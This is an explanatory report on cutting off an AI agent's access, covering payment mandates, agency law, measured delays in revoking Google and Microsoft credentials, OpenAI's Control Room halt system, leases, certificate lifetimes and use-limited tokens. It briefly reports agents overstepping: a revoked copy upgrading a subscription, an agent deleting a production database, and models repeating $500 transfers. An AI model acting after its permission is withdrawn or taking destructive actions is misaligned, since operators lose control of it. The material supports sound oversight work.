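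It is also uncertain whether an agent acting alone can authorise a standing payment from a US consumer's account. Regulation E requires written authorisation that the consumer has signed or similarly authenticated. According to the CFPB's commentary, the authorisation must come from the consumer, not from a merchant on their behalf. The commentary does not mention AI agents, but a consumer whose agent ticked the box alone could argue that the authorisation was never valid. AP2's open mandates are safer in this respect because the user personally approves the conditions.

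### Payments authorised but not yet settled

A card payment has at least two stages. At authorisation, the card issuer approves the charge and sets the money aside. At capture, the merchant asks for the money, and the banks then settle the payment between them. A shop might get authorisation for the price of a laptop when the agent orders it and capture the money three days later, when the laptop ships.

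Revoking a permission after the card issuer approves a payment but before the seller collects the money may be too late. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* states that an expired token can no longer be used to confirm a payment. Neither that rule nor Stripe's rule on revocation withdraws an approval the card issuer has already given. If the seller gets approval at 09:00 and the business revokes the token at 09:05, the seller can probably still collect the money days later.

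The approval expires without a payment if the merchant doesn't capture the money in time. For online card payments, it usually lasts seven days, according to Stripe, although merchants can sometimes extend it. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* lists shorter periods for some payments, such as two days for Mastercard and just under five for Visa. Merchants with a Stripe account in Japan can hold many payments in yen for up to 30 days.

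The company's best option during this period is to ask the merchant to cancel the order. The merchant can then release the hold, which is simpler than taking the money and returning it. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* describes a "Cancel" button that replaces the "Refund" button for these payments. The card issuer will usually not remove an approved charge at the customer's request, so if the merchant refuses, the company may have to wait until the payment goes through and then dispute it.

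AP2 can create a longer gap because a closed mandate may include a future payment date. An agent could approve a purchase today that the processor carries out next month without any further action by the agent. An operator who revokes the agent in the meantime has to find the closed mandate and ask the merchant or the credential provider to stop the payment.

### Debts that remain after the payments stop

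The bank can stop the payments, but this does not end the company's contract with the data site. The FCA reminds customers that after cancelling a recurring payment, they are still responsible for anything they owe under the contract.

Suppose the office agent signed up for a year at $200 a month, and the company stops the payments after four months. If the contract doesn't allow early cancellation, the data site can claim the remaining eight payments, which total $1,600, and perhaps late fees. If the site charges the company after the payments are stopped, the bank may have to refund the charge even though the company still owes the money. The site would then send a bill or go to court.

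Newer forms of payment do not change this. When a customer's token has expired or reached its cap, Lago treats a charge to it as a failed payment and starts sending reminders. A low cap therefore limits how much a merchant can collect automatically, but not how much the agent can promise to pay. An agent with a $50 token could still accept a two-year contract if the merchant's terms allowed it.

The company should cancel both the contract with the merchant and the payment mandate with the bank, and ask the merchant for written confirmation. It may need to log in to the agent's merchant account to do this. If the agent registered with its own email address and the company has deleted that mailbox, nobody can receive the password-reset message or confirm the cancellation. It is safer to redirect the mailbox to an employee and delete it only after the last subscription has ended.

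### When a merchant can still rely on the agent

An agent can also create new debts after the company has withdrawn its permission. Suppose the company tells its staff on Monday that the office agent no longer acts for it. On Tuesday a copy of the agent, still running on a forgotten server, upgrades a data subscription from $200 to $500 a month. The data site has dealt with the agent for a year, the company has paid every bill, and nobody has told the site that the agent no longer acts for the company.

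If the agent were a human employee, US law would probably favour the data site. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of American case law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority when the principal, here the company, has permitted it to act. It has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that it has permission.

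Under section 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. The company had paid the agent's bills for a year, which gave the data site a reason to believe this, and an announcement to the company's own staff did not change that. A court could therefore hold the company to the upgrade.

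The simplest remedy is to tell the merchant. If the company had emailed the data site on Monday, the site could hardly have claimed on Tuesday that it believed the agent still acted for the company. The contractual "kill switch" in *Law at the Speed of AI* would have this effect only if it also reached the merchant. A very unusual order might itself be a warning. If an agent that has only bought market data orders 40 laptops, the seller may have to ask whether the company wants them.

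An end date helps if the merchant can see it. A merchant that receives a mandate valid until June 30 has little reason to rely on it in July, but the merchant cannot see an instruction kept only in the company's own files. Another reason to keep lifetimes short is that a signed mandate can be used against the operator. AP2 is designed so that mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, and an unexpired mandate would support the merchant's claim that it believed the agent had permission.

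A thief who uses the agent's account is a harder case. Apparent authority has to come from the principal's own words or conduct, and the company never presented the thief as its agent. The merchant would reply that it saw the same account and card as always. The outcome would depend largely on the merchant's terms, which often make customers responsible for all activity in their accounts.

Lawyers disagree about whether agency law applies to software. The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, because an agent must be a person, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The company can still be bound by the upgrade, because the program's order may count as the company's own, in which case the merchant doesn't need the doctrine of apparent authority. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted,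 also accepts that automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

Treating the agent as a tool can leave the operator to pay for nearly all of its mistakes. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for applying agency law to software instead. The operator would then be bound by deals the software had actual or apparent authority to make, but a merchant could not enforce a deal it should have known was outside that authority.

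Under this proposal, it is hard to decide what a merchant can reasonably believe. With human employees, courts can look at what people in a given job normally do. A purchasing manager, for example, can normally order supplies. People have much less shared experience of what a software agent may normally buy or how long its permission lasts.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives some idea of how a tribunal may approach the question. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline was still running the chatbot at the time, so the decision is only indirect evidence about an agent whose operator has tried to shut it down.

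Under Regulation E, if a US consumer gives another person a debit card or other means of access to an account, that person's transfers generally do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. How this applies to software is unclear, though a bank could argue that the "person" is the business that runs the agent. A consumer who has given an agent a debit card should therefore also notify the bank on the day they revoke the agent's access, even if no payment is due for weeks.

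## How the delay is measured and what tests have found

When an administrator deletes a key or disables an account, the service usually confirms the change within seconds but may keep accepting the credential for longer. Outsiders can measure this delay. Tests published in 2026 found delays from a few seconds to 23 minutes for Google and Microsoft credentials.

### The basic test

The tester creates a credential and sends a few requests to check that it works. The tester then revokes it, notes the time, and keeps sending harmless requests, such as reads of a test file. The last request the service accepts marks the end of the revocation window.

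To find the last request the service accepts, the tester has to keep sending requests for some time after the refusals begin. A revocation reaches a service's servers at different times, so one server may refuse a request that another accepts a second later.

The tester also has to check why the service refused a request. When ERNW tested Microsoft's tokens, one service refused the first request, before anyone had revoked anything. The error code showed that the cause was a limit on the number of requests, and the problem went away when the testers used a different program's identifier. It helps to send some requests with a second, unrevoked credential. If both credentials stop working at the same moment, the cause is probably an outage.

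When a revocation test is repeated, access must be fully restored before each trial. ERNW found that after an administrator re-enabled a disabled account, the change took at least 15 minutes to reach Microsoft's services. A tester who began the next trial too soon might have mistaken a refusal left over from the previous trial for a very fast response to the new revocation.

### What a test can miss

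Suppose a fraction f of a service's servers still accept a revoked key, and each request reaches a server at random. The chance that n requests in a row all miss those servers is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the servers still accept the key and the tester sends four requests a second for a minute, there is about a 9% chance that all 240 requests miss those servers and the tester wrongly concludes that the key no longer works. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/f requests, where f is the fraction of servers that still accept the key. At the same rate, that means 300 requests over 75 seconds if f is 1%, or 3,000 requests over more than 12 minutes if f is 0.1%.

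A service may send all requests from one place, or over one connection, to the same few servers rather than spreading them at random. A tester in New York may therefore never reach a server elsewhere that still accepts the revoked key.

The measured window is therefore a lower bound. An accepted request proves that the revoked key worked at that moment, but the key may still work after a run of refusals. Someone who sends requests faster, or from more places, may find that the same key works for longer.

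### Why the longest delay matters

The median delay is useful for comparing services, but the longest delay in the trials is a better guide for a company that has deleted a stolen key and wants to know when the thief can no longer use it. If the median is 16 minutes and the company stops watching the account after 16 minutes, it will have stopped too early about half the time.

Even the longest delay in a small set of trials is probably too short. If conditions stay the same, the chance that one more trial will outlast all k earlier ones is

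1/(k + 1),

which is one in 11 after ten trials and one in four after three. Put another way, ten trials have a 35% chance of including none of the slowest tenth of revocations. It takes 29 trials to bring that below 5%.

The maximum delay is easier to establish when the tester knows how the system works. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a research prototype in which a broker carries out an agent's request only if the agent has a valid certificate. The broker checks a revocation service for updates every five seconds. The researchers revoked certificates and measured the time until the broker refused every request. The mean delay was 2.6 seconds and the longest was 5.2 seconds.

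Those results fit the design, because a revocation falls at a random point in the five-second cycle. The average wait is therefore about half a cycle and the longest is a full cycle, plus a little time for the network. The researchers also tested 1,000 cases in which the broker could not get updates from the revocation service. In every case, the broker failed closed once its stored answer expired.

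An operator of such a system could calculate the maximum delay in advance. Customers of Google and Microsoft do not know enough about those companies' systems to do this, so they have to rely on tests.

### Google API keys

In May 2026, the security software company Aikido published Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, which reports tests of the keys that programs use for Google services such as Maps and the Gemini AI models.

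Leon ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the East Coast of the United States. In each, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. He chose this rate to reach as many of Google's servers as possible without burdening them.

The shortest window was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16, and the longest nearly 23. If the office agent's cloud key had been one of these keys and the administrator had deleted it at 09:20, the thief might have been able to use it until almost 09:43.

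Access did not fade predictably. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial but only 5% in another. An agent that repeats failed requests could therefore keep working through much of the window, though more slowly. An agent that calls the service once an hour might get a refusal on its first attempt, and an administrator who saw this could wrongly conclude that the key had stopped working everywhere.

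In a second experiment, Leon rented machines from Google in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. In each of five trials, he deleted one key and sent requests from all three places at once. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the American machine succeeded, as did 60% from the European one and 32% from the Asian one. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one.

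Leon could not explain why the deletion seemed to take effect sooner farther from the United States. The figures do not show which of Google's servers were slow, because a machine in Singapore may send its requests to servers elsewhere. Since the results differed by location, a test from one place can give a misleading picture of the whole service.

The delay depended on the type of credential. Keys for Maps and for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, behaved like those for Gemini. But a newer type of Gemini key stopped working about a minute after deletion, and service account keys after about five seconds. Leon does not report how many trials produced these two figures. A program normally uses a service account key to obtain an access token, and deleting the key does not cancel tokens the program already has, so its access can last longer than five seconds.

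Leon also cites research by Eduard Agavriloae that found a delay of about four seconds for deleted AWS access keys.

Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood its position, the delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. Many of Google's cloud services are "eventually consistent", so a change spreads gradually and servers may give different answers in the meantime. This helps a worldwide service stay fast, because a server can answer a request without checking with all the others.

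Leon accepts that such systems are hard to build but objects to using this approach for credentials. His best evidence is that Google revokes two other types of key much faster. This weakens the argument that a delay of many minutes is unavoidable at Google's scale, although an outsider cannot tell how much work changing the older keys would take.

Leon's complaint about the deletion message is harder to answer. Google tells customers that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests", but in the tests deleted keys kept working for several minutes. Customers cannot speed up the revocation or confirm that it is complete. Google's public documentation describes a similar delay for its permissions system, but Leon found no specific warning about API keys.

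A company can still watch for use of the deleted key. Google's console graphs requests by credential, and during one trial it showed the key's successful requests. Refused requests were less informative, because Google groups those from every deleted key under one label. A refusal might come from a thief using the key the company has just deleted, or from a forgotten program using a key deleted last week.

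Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation, about seven minutes longer than the longest window he saw. This is sensible, but ten trials cannot rule out a longer delay.

The delay also causes trouble for companies that create a new key for each task and delete it afterwards. If a task takes two minutes and the key still works for another 20 after deletion, the key is exposed for 11 times as long as the company needs it.

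A spot check a few weeks later produced the same behaviour, which makes a temporary fault at Google unlikely. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reported the findings but did not repeat the tests, so the figures come from one company. Google may have changed its systems since.

### Microsoft access tokens

Entra notifies some Microsoft services of events such as the deletion of a user's account, so that they can refuse a token before it expires. Microsoft calls these notices Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) and says that services enforce the revocations in "near real time". ERNW tested how many services take part and how quickly they react, and published its results in September 2026.

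To count the services that support Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), ERNW ran a script that requested an Entra token for every known Microsoft service, using the identifiers of five Microsoft programs with wide access. Entra marks a token if the service supports CAE. The script obtained tokens for 780 services, but ERNW could not check 40 of the tokens because they were encrypted. Of the other 740, only 33 (about 4.5%) had the mark.

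In this percentage, a little-used service counts as much as Microsoft's mail service, so the figure understates how much everyday work the system covers. The 33 include mail, shared files, Teams and Microsoft Graph, through which programs can reach many other services. But ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, or in Azure Resource Manager, which controls their rented servers. An agent that manages a company's cloud systems is likely to use both. The count may rise, since Microsoft announced support for its Power Platform in August 2026.

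A service's support for CAE has no effect on a program that requests an ordinary token, and neither Entra nor the service requires the revocable kind. ERNW found that Microsoft's own administration website used an ordinary token for Graph. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) examined 30 days of a small organisation's sign-in records and found only 38 sign-ins with CAE tokens, for three Microsoft programs. An administrator can filter Entra's sign-in records in the same way to see which kind of token an agent has been using.

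For the speed test, ERNW chose the four services that Microsoft's documentation names and eight events that should end access. It ran each combination three times, for 96 measurements. A script obtained a CAE token for a test user and called the service every ten seconds. A tester then triggered the event by hand, and timing stopped when the service first rejected the token.

Deleting the user's account was the most reliable way to end access, and nearly always did so within 10 to 40 seconds. The results for six other events varied more.

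| Event | SharePoint and Teams | Microsoft Graph | Exchange Online (mail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator disables the account | 10–30 seconds | 20 seconds to 2 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| User changes the password | Mostly 10–30 seconds | Mostly 10–30 seconds, once 5 minutes | Mostly about 5 minutes |
| Administrator resets the password | Mostly 20–40 seconds | Often 2–5 minutes | Often 2–5 minutes |
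| Administrator requires a second login step for this user | Mostly 30–40 seconds | 40 seconds to 5 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Administrator revokes all refresh tokens | Mostly 10–20 seconds | Mostly about 5 minutes | Mostly about 5 minutes |
| Microsoft's software rates the user as high-risk | Mostly 2–3 minutes | Under 3 minutes twice, about 5 minutes once | Mostly about 5 minutes |

If the office agent's mailbox had been on Exchange Online and the thief had held a CAE token, revoking the refresh tokens at 09:20 would probably have ended access at about 09:25 instead of 10:10. The thief could still have copied a good deal of mail in those five minutes.

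The eighth event was a move to another network. ERNW set a rule that allowed access only from the company's network, obtained a token there, and then used it from a home connection. Every service refused it at once, so ERNW recorded a delay of 0 seconds. Insinuator cites this as evidence that Microsoft's system for notifying services is sound. The evidence is weak because nobody had revoked the token, which still worked inside the company's network. Each service may have compared the caller's address with a rule it already had.

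Some events that might be expected to end access had no effect. The second-login event occurs only when an administrator uses an older setting for individual users. Many companies now require the second step through a general policy, and doing so did not revoke the test user's token. A new high-risk rating also did not revoke the token if the user was already rated high-risk, even after 20 minutes.

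The delays of about five minutes occurred too often to be a coincidence, and ERNW suspects a regular internal process. One possible explanation is that a service stores the result of checking a new token for five minutes. If so, revoking each token soon after its first use would produce delays of nearly five minutes, while revoking tokens at random moments would produce delays about half as long on average. Testers could check this by varying how long they use the token before revoking it.

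Insinuator calls the results "directional indicators", since three runs at ten-second intervals are too few for precise figures. A bigger limitation is that ERNW stopped timing at the first refusal. In some runs a service accepted further requests after that, presumably because some of its servers had not yet received the revocation, so the revocation window was longer than the recorded time.

The first refusal can come long before the last acceptance. In the Google trial where 79% of requests still succeeded after a minute, the rest were failing at almost one a second, given the rate at which Leon sent requests. Measuring only to the first refusal would have given a delay of about a minute at most, yet Leon's shortest window was nearly eight minutes. Comparing ERNW's five minutes with Leon's 23 therefore does not establish how much faster Microsoft is than Google.

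All eight of ERNW's events concerned a user's account, so the results apply to an agent that works through an employee's account but may not apply to one with its own identity in Entra.

Microsoft lets some CAE tokens last up to 28 hours, reasoning that a token no longer needs a short lifetime if services are notified quickly when to refuse it. But if the notification never arrives, or the reason for cutting off the agent is not on Microsoft's list of events, a thief could use the token for more than a day instead of 90 minutes. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 services. A company can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

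### Stopping a model's output

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* reported a different kind of delay, between a decision to stop or pause a job and the halt of the model's output. It describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. OpenAI designed the system to fail closed, so that model output also stops if the system itself goes down.

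This figure measures how soon a model stops producing text and commands, not how soon anyone else stops accepting its credentials. If a model had already put a Google API key into a script on another company's server, Control Room could halt the model in 35 seconds and the script would keep running. Somebody would have to delete the key, and even after that the script might go on using it for another 23 minutes.

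OpenAI measures the delay from the decision to intervene, while Leon measures it from the deletion of the key and so excludes the time an operator needs to find out which keys an agent holds.

The gap matters less for a model that has no outside credentials. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, lists sandboxes (isolated environments) as its protection during research. But an office agent needs access to other companies' services to do its work.

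### Testing jobs and payments

Nobody appears to have published a test that follows an agent's scheduled jobs or payments from the revocation order to their last effect. The closest experiments cover work already under way, and they record whether an effect occurred but not how long it took.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents by cancelling a run while one of its tools was working. In every framework, at least one common way of running the tool allowed its action to take place after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The tests used no AI model, since the fault lay in how the frameworks handle cancellation.

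Zhu and Wang tested what it takes to stop an action that an agent has already scheduled. Their test program ensured that confirmation of the cancellation arrived before the action was due. The action still went ahead in both cases where the program only cancelled the task, and in the one case where the issuer stopped granting new permissions but the receiving end had no instruction to refuse old ones. With that instruction, the receiving end rejected the action in both cases. It also did so after a restart, and when a second process tried to act on out-of-date information.

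These were 17 small cases on one machine, with simulated services and no outside company, so they don't measure how often such failures occur in practice. They are more useful for showing that a test should check the system that would carry out the job, rather than the one that sent it.

Zhu and Wang also allow for three results instead of two: the agent's permission has no remaining effects, it still has some, or there is too little evidence to tell. They prove that the third result is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose an outside service does not reveal whether it still holds a delayed instruction from the agent, and offers no way to block one. The service looks the same from outside whether or not the instruction exists, so no test can be right in both cases. In their scheme, "cannot tell" never becomes "stopped" just because time has passed.

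A full test of scheduled jobs and standing payments would have to measure time from the revocation order and keep a separate record for each one the agent left behind.

| What the agent left | When the clock stops | How long to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | The last effect of the last run | Several times the interval between runs |
| Queued message | A worker completes or discards it | Until the queue would have deleted it anyway |
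| Retry of a failed request | The last attempt | Past the longest wait between attempts |
| Webhook | The last event that causes any work | Until the tester has triggered the event several times |
| Saved card or payment mandate | The last payment taken, with the date of any refund | At least two billing dates |

The tester should also record which identity each job ran under and whether anybody had to intervene by hand. Counting the effects as well as timing them is useful, because a job that sends one report in an hour does less harm than one that sends 10,000 emails.

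Scheduled jobs take much longer to test than keys. A tester can send four requests a second with a deleted key, but can observe a weekly job only once a week. Five days without a run don't show that the job has stopped, because it may not have been due. Even after a longer wait, "no run in 30 days" is a more accurate result to report than "stopped".

Setting the test job to run every minute would shorten the test and show how quickly a scheduler responds after an administrator disables the job's owner. But it would not test rules that take effect only after weeks, such as GitHub's 60-day limit on inactive public repositories. For those, the tester has to wait or ask the company that runs the scheduler.

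Payments are slower still, but a company could test them safely by controlling both sides. It would set up a small merchant account, save one of its own cards to it, and charge the card a dollar. It would then ask the card issuer to cancel the permission and, with the issuer's agreement, try to charge the card again on each later billing date. Each time, it would record whether the issuer approved the charge, whether money left the account, and how many days any refund took. Payment companies' test systems for developers would not be a substitute, because no real bank takes part.

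The timing of the cancellation should vary between trials. Cancelling ten days before the billing date tests whether the bank can stop a payment at all, and cancelling the day before tests whether it meets its deadline. Some trials should also replace the card, to find out how often a card network passes the new details to a merchant whose permission the customer has cancelled.

The FCA's 2013 review of cancelled card payments comes closest to such a test, but it did not measure how long merchants could keep collecting after a cancellation failed.

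## Credentials that end on their own

In the tests of Google and Microsoft credentials, access continued until the servers received notice of the revocation. A credential with an expiry date stops working even if no notice arrives. An agent that still has permission must therefore keep renewing its credential, and the issuer can cut the agent off by refusing the next renewal.

### Permission as a lease

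Computer scientists call this arrangement a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, defined it as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. They were trying to keep copied files up to date. Workstations in their system kept temporary copies of files from a central server, and checking the server before every use would have been safe but slow.

With a lease, the server promises not to change a file for, say, ten seconds unless the workstation agrees. A program that opens the file again after five seconds can use the local copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, the workstation has to ask again. Before installing a new version of the file, the server asks every workstation with a lease for approval. If one has crashed, the server waits until its lease runs out and then makes the change.

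The same reasoning works for revocation. An issuer that cannot reach a verifier can still be sure that the verifier will refuse a token after at most one lifetime. But a thief whom a company is cutting off can act throughout that wait, whereas waiting does no harm in the file system because the old version stays correct until the server replaces it.

Leases also require reasonably accurate clocks. A verifier whose clock is ten minutes slow will accept a token for ten minutes after it expires, while a fast clock will make it refuse valid tokens, which is a nuisance but safe. The same was true of Gray and Cheriton's workstations.

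### How short a lifetime can be

Suppose an agent makes R requests a second and its credential lasts L seconds. If the agent renews only when it needs to make a request and finds that the credential has expired, each renewal covers that request and about R × L more. The share of requests that need a renewal is then

1/(1 + RL).

Gray and Cheriton recorded 0.864 file reads a second, so a ten-second lease cut checks to about 10% of the number needed without leases. By the same formula, a 30-second lease would have cut them to about 4%, a small further reduction for three times the delay. They concluded that about ten seconds was a good choice for their system.

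An office agent that makes one request a second would need to renew its token on 1.6% of requests if the token lasted one minute, and on 0.03% if it lasted one hour. The company running it would hardly notice the difference, but a large token issuer would. With 100 million tokens in constant use, the issuer would handle about 28,000 renewals a second if tokens lasted one hour, and about 1.7 million if they lasted one minute.

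Outages are a bigger problem than traffic. If agents renew only at expiry, and their expiry times are evenly spread, a five-minute outage stops about 8% of agents with one-hour tokens and all those with five-minute tokens. An agent that renews halfway through each token's lifetime can keep working through any outage shorter than half a lifetime.

According to Encryption Consulting, Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, stopped issuing them for two and a half hours in May 2026. A website that renewed a six-day certificate halfway through its life would have had about three days to spare. The same halt at an issuer of one-hour tokens would have locked out every agent that relied on it.

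Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks", though it does not publish figures. It chose instead to rely on its revocation notices and make some tokens last longer. It lists fewer renewals as a benefit for its Power Platform because they make the service more resilient. User experience matters less for an agent that renews its tokens unattended, but the reliability problem applies to agents too.

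A system can give different permissions different lifetimes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent start with few permissions and lease others as a task requires, with shorter leases for more powerful ones. Permission to read might last 60 minutes and permission to write 20. The agent would pay for extra permissions from a limited budget and could return them early to save some of it. The issuer would enforce the limits, so they would hold even if the agent ignored the prices. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and it remains an open question whether agents would respond to the prices.

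### Time limits on refresh tokens

A short-lived access token offers little protection if the agent can use a refresh token to renew it indefinitely. The original OAuth standard sets no limit on how long refresh tokens last and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Many issuers now set limits, but an app has no standard way to find out what they are.

*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) is a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group. It would have the issuer report how long the app may hold a refresh token without using it, and how long the user's permission lasts, however often the app renews its tokens.

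In the draft's example, the app must exchange its refresh token at least every 7 days, and the user has given permission for 10 days.

| Day | What the app does | Time left to use the refresh token | Time left on the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives its first tokens | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | Exchanges the refresh token | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | Exchanges it again | 3 days | 3 days |

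On day 7, the app gets only three more days, because a refresh token may not outlast the permission behind it. In general, a refresh token issued on day t expires on day

min(t + 7, 10).

If the app had not used its first refresh token by day 8, the issuer would have refused it, although the permission had two days left.

The 7-day limit ends forgotten tokens, such as one in an old backup of the agent's memory. An agent or a thief can avoid that limit by renewing every hour, but the 10-day limit still stops them. If the company abandoned its office agent on day 2 and told nobody, the agent would lose access to the mailbox on day 10. Access tokens must also expire by the time the permission does, so an agent cannot gain an extra hour by renewing at the last minute.

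The user can extend the permission, and the draft suggests that apps request an extension before it expires. If the user agrees, the issuer should also extend the refresh tokens whose lifetimes it had shortened, which could include a stolen copy. The limit therefore works only if users sometimes refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite one supplier's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Staff who receive a renewal request from their company every ten days may approve it without thinking.

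Watson lets issuers leave out both limits or report a permission that lasts ten years. The May version of the draft expired on November 9, 2026, because such drafts last six months unless somebody renews or replaces them.

### The example of web certificates

Websites have faced the same choice between revocation and expiry for much longer. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser can check the signature by itself, as a mailbox does with a self-contained token. If a thief copies the website's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but the revocation works only if it reaches the browser.

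To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a browser can query the authority or use a published list of revoked certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a decision by a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, explains why neither method works well enough. One web page may load content from dozens of domains, each with its own certificate to check. The queries slow the page down, and when they fail, the browser may abandon them. Authorities also sometimes miss the deadlines for revoking certificates, which can be as short as 24 hours. By contrast, the ballot describes browsers' enforcement of expiry dates as "incredibly reliable".

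The group therefore voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. Of the 30 certificate authorities that took part, 25 voted in favour and five abstained. The main browser makers, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, all voted in favour. DigiCert, a certificate authority, gives the full timetable.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 to March 14, 2027 | 200 days |
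| March 15, 2027 to March 14, 2029 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

Some certificate authorities already go further. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives a default lifetime of 90 days, with a maximum of 45 planned by February 2028. Since January 2026, websites have also been able to choose certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) says these reduce the need for revocation, which has been unreliable. ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, decided to leave the web addresses for revocation checks out of its six-day certificates.

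Let's Encrypt has no plans to make six-day certificates the default, because not every website has automated its renewals. It originally chose 90 days because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Companies with agents face a similar transition, because a one-hour credential is practical only if software renews it.

The ballot also deals with a weakness that a short lifetime does not fix. An authority may issue a new certificate without checking again who controls the domain, if it has checked recently enough. If it can rely on a check for up to r days and a certificate lasts L days, someone who loses the domain just after the check can hold a valid certificate for up to

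r + L

days. Under the old limits this was 398 + 398 = 796 days. Under the final ones it will be 10 + 47 = 57 days. ISRG plans to cut its own period for reusing a check from 30 days to 7 hours by 2028.

An issuer of agent credentials also needs to consider how often it checks the employee's permission. If it renews a one-hour token every hour but checks permission only once a week, a revoked agent can keep its access for a week and an hour.

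Website certificates were easier to reform in one respect, because they have to work in a few widely used browsers, and the browser makers could impose a shorter maximum lifetime on everyone. An agent's credentials come from many unrelated services, and each sets its own lifetimes.

### Credentials with a limited number of uses

An expiry date limits how long an agent can act after it loses permission, but not how much it can do in that time. In one extra minute of access, a person might read a few emails, while a fast agent might make thousands of requests.

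Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares several ways of limiting the damage. If an agent performs v actions a second and its credential lasts L seconds, it can perform up to

v × L

unauthorised actions after the operator revokes its permission. With a credential that allows only n actions, it can perform at most n. The issuer grants the credential with a counter set to n, and each action reduces the counter by one. At zero, the agent has to ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if the operator has revoked the permission. An agent that has already used k of its actions when the order comes has n − k left, however fast it works.

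Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent that takes 100 actions per time step and loses its permission at the start.

| Method | Calculation | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Credential expires after 60 steps | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Agent's permission is checked every 23 steps, with one step of network delay | 100 × (23 + 1) | 2,400 |
| Revocation message takes five steps to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
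| Credential allows 50 actions | 50 | 50 |

All ten runs of each method gave exactly the calculated figure, because the simulated agent works at a constant speed. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real systems.

The improvement from 6,000 to 50 also requires more renewals. Over 6,000 actions, the expiring credential needs one renewal and the 50-use credential needs 120. A credential that expired after half a time step would allow the same 50 actions and need the same number of renewals. But counting uses has the advantage that the operator does not have to know the agent's speed in advance, because an agent that suddenly works ten times faster runs out of uses ten times sooner.

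With a slow agent, a use limit can be worse than an expiry date. An agent that makes one request a day could go on using a 50-use credential for seven weeks after the revocation. It is safer to combine the two limits, so that the number of unauthorised actions is at most

min(n, v × L).

Parakhin's other simulations support this. In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, a 60-use limit allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised actions, while an expiry date allowed 29.9. The second figure was lower partly because the expiring credentials had only 20 steps left at revocation. In a third simulation, a use limit allowed 16 unauthorised actions and an expiry date allowed 2,951. This comparison is unfair to expiry because the simulation ran for only 300 steps and the credentials were set to last 3,000, so none could expire.

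The limit applies to each credential separately. An agent with ten credentials that allow 50 uses each can still perform 500 actions, and more if its helpers have credentials of their own.

The most serious objection is that limiting the number of actions may do little to limit the harm. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging n actions. The paper's example of a dangerous agent is one that deleted a company's production database, which can take a single command. A limit of 50 actions would not have prevented that. A thief could also export a whole mailbox with the first request.

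One response is to require that a person approve each of the most harmful actions, and then to issue a credential that works only once. But agents often repeat requests. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with approval to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. Because the first credential is used up, the issuer provides another, and the agent transfers a second $500.

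To measure how often this might happen, the researchers gave models from three families 282 high-risk tasks and made the outcome of the first attempt unclear. Across 10,152 runs, the models requested the same action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when a confirmation went missing and 24% when the task restarted or passed to another agent. An issuer that tracked only used tokens granted a new one every time.

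The issuer should count uses of the person's approval, not of each token. Xu and colleagues built two systems that do this, and neither allowed a duplicate in their tests. One gives the agent a signed description of what it may do, and the other keeps everything on the server. They worked equally well, which suggests that the issuer's permanent record matters more than the form of the token. The same record contains revocations, so an action cannot start if the operator has already revoked the approval.

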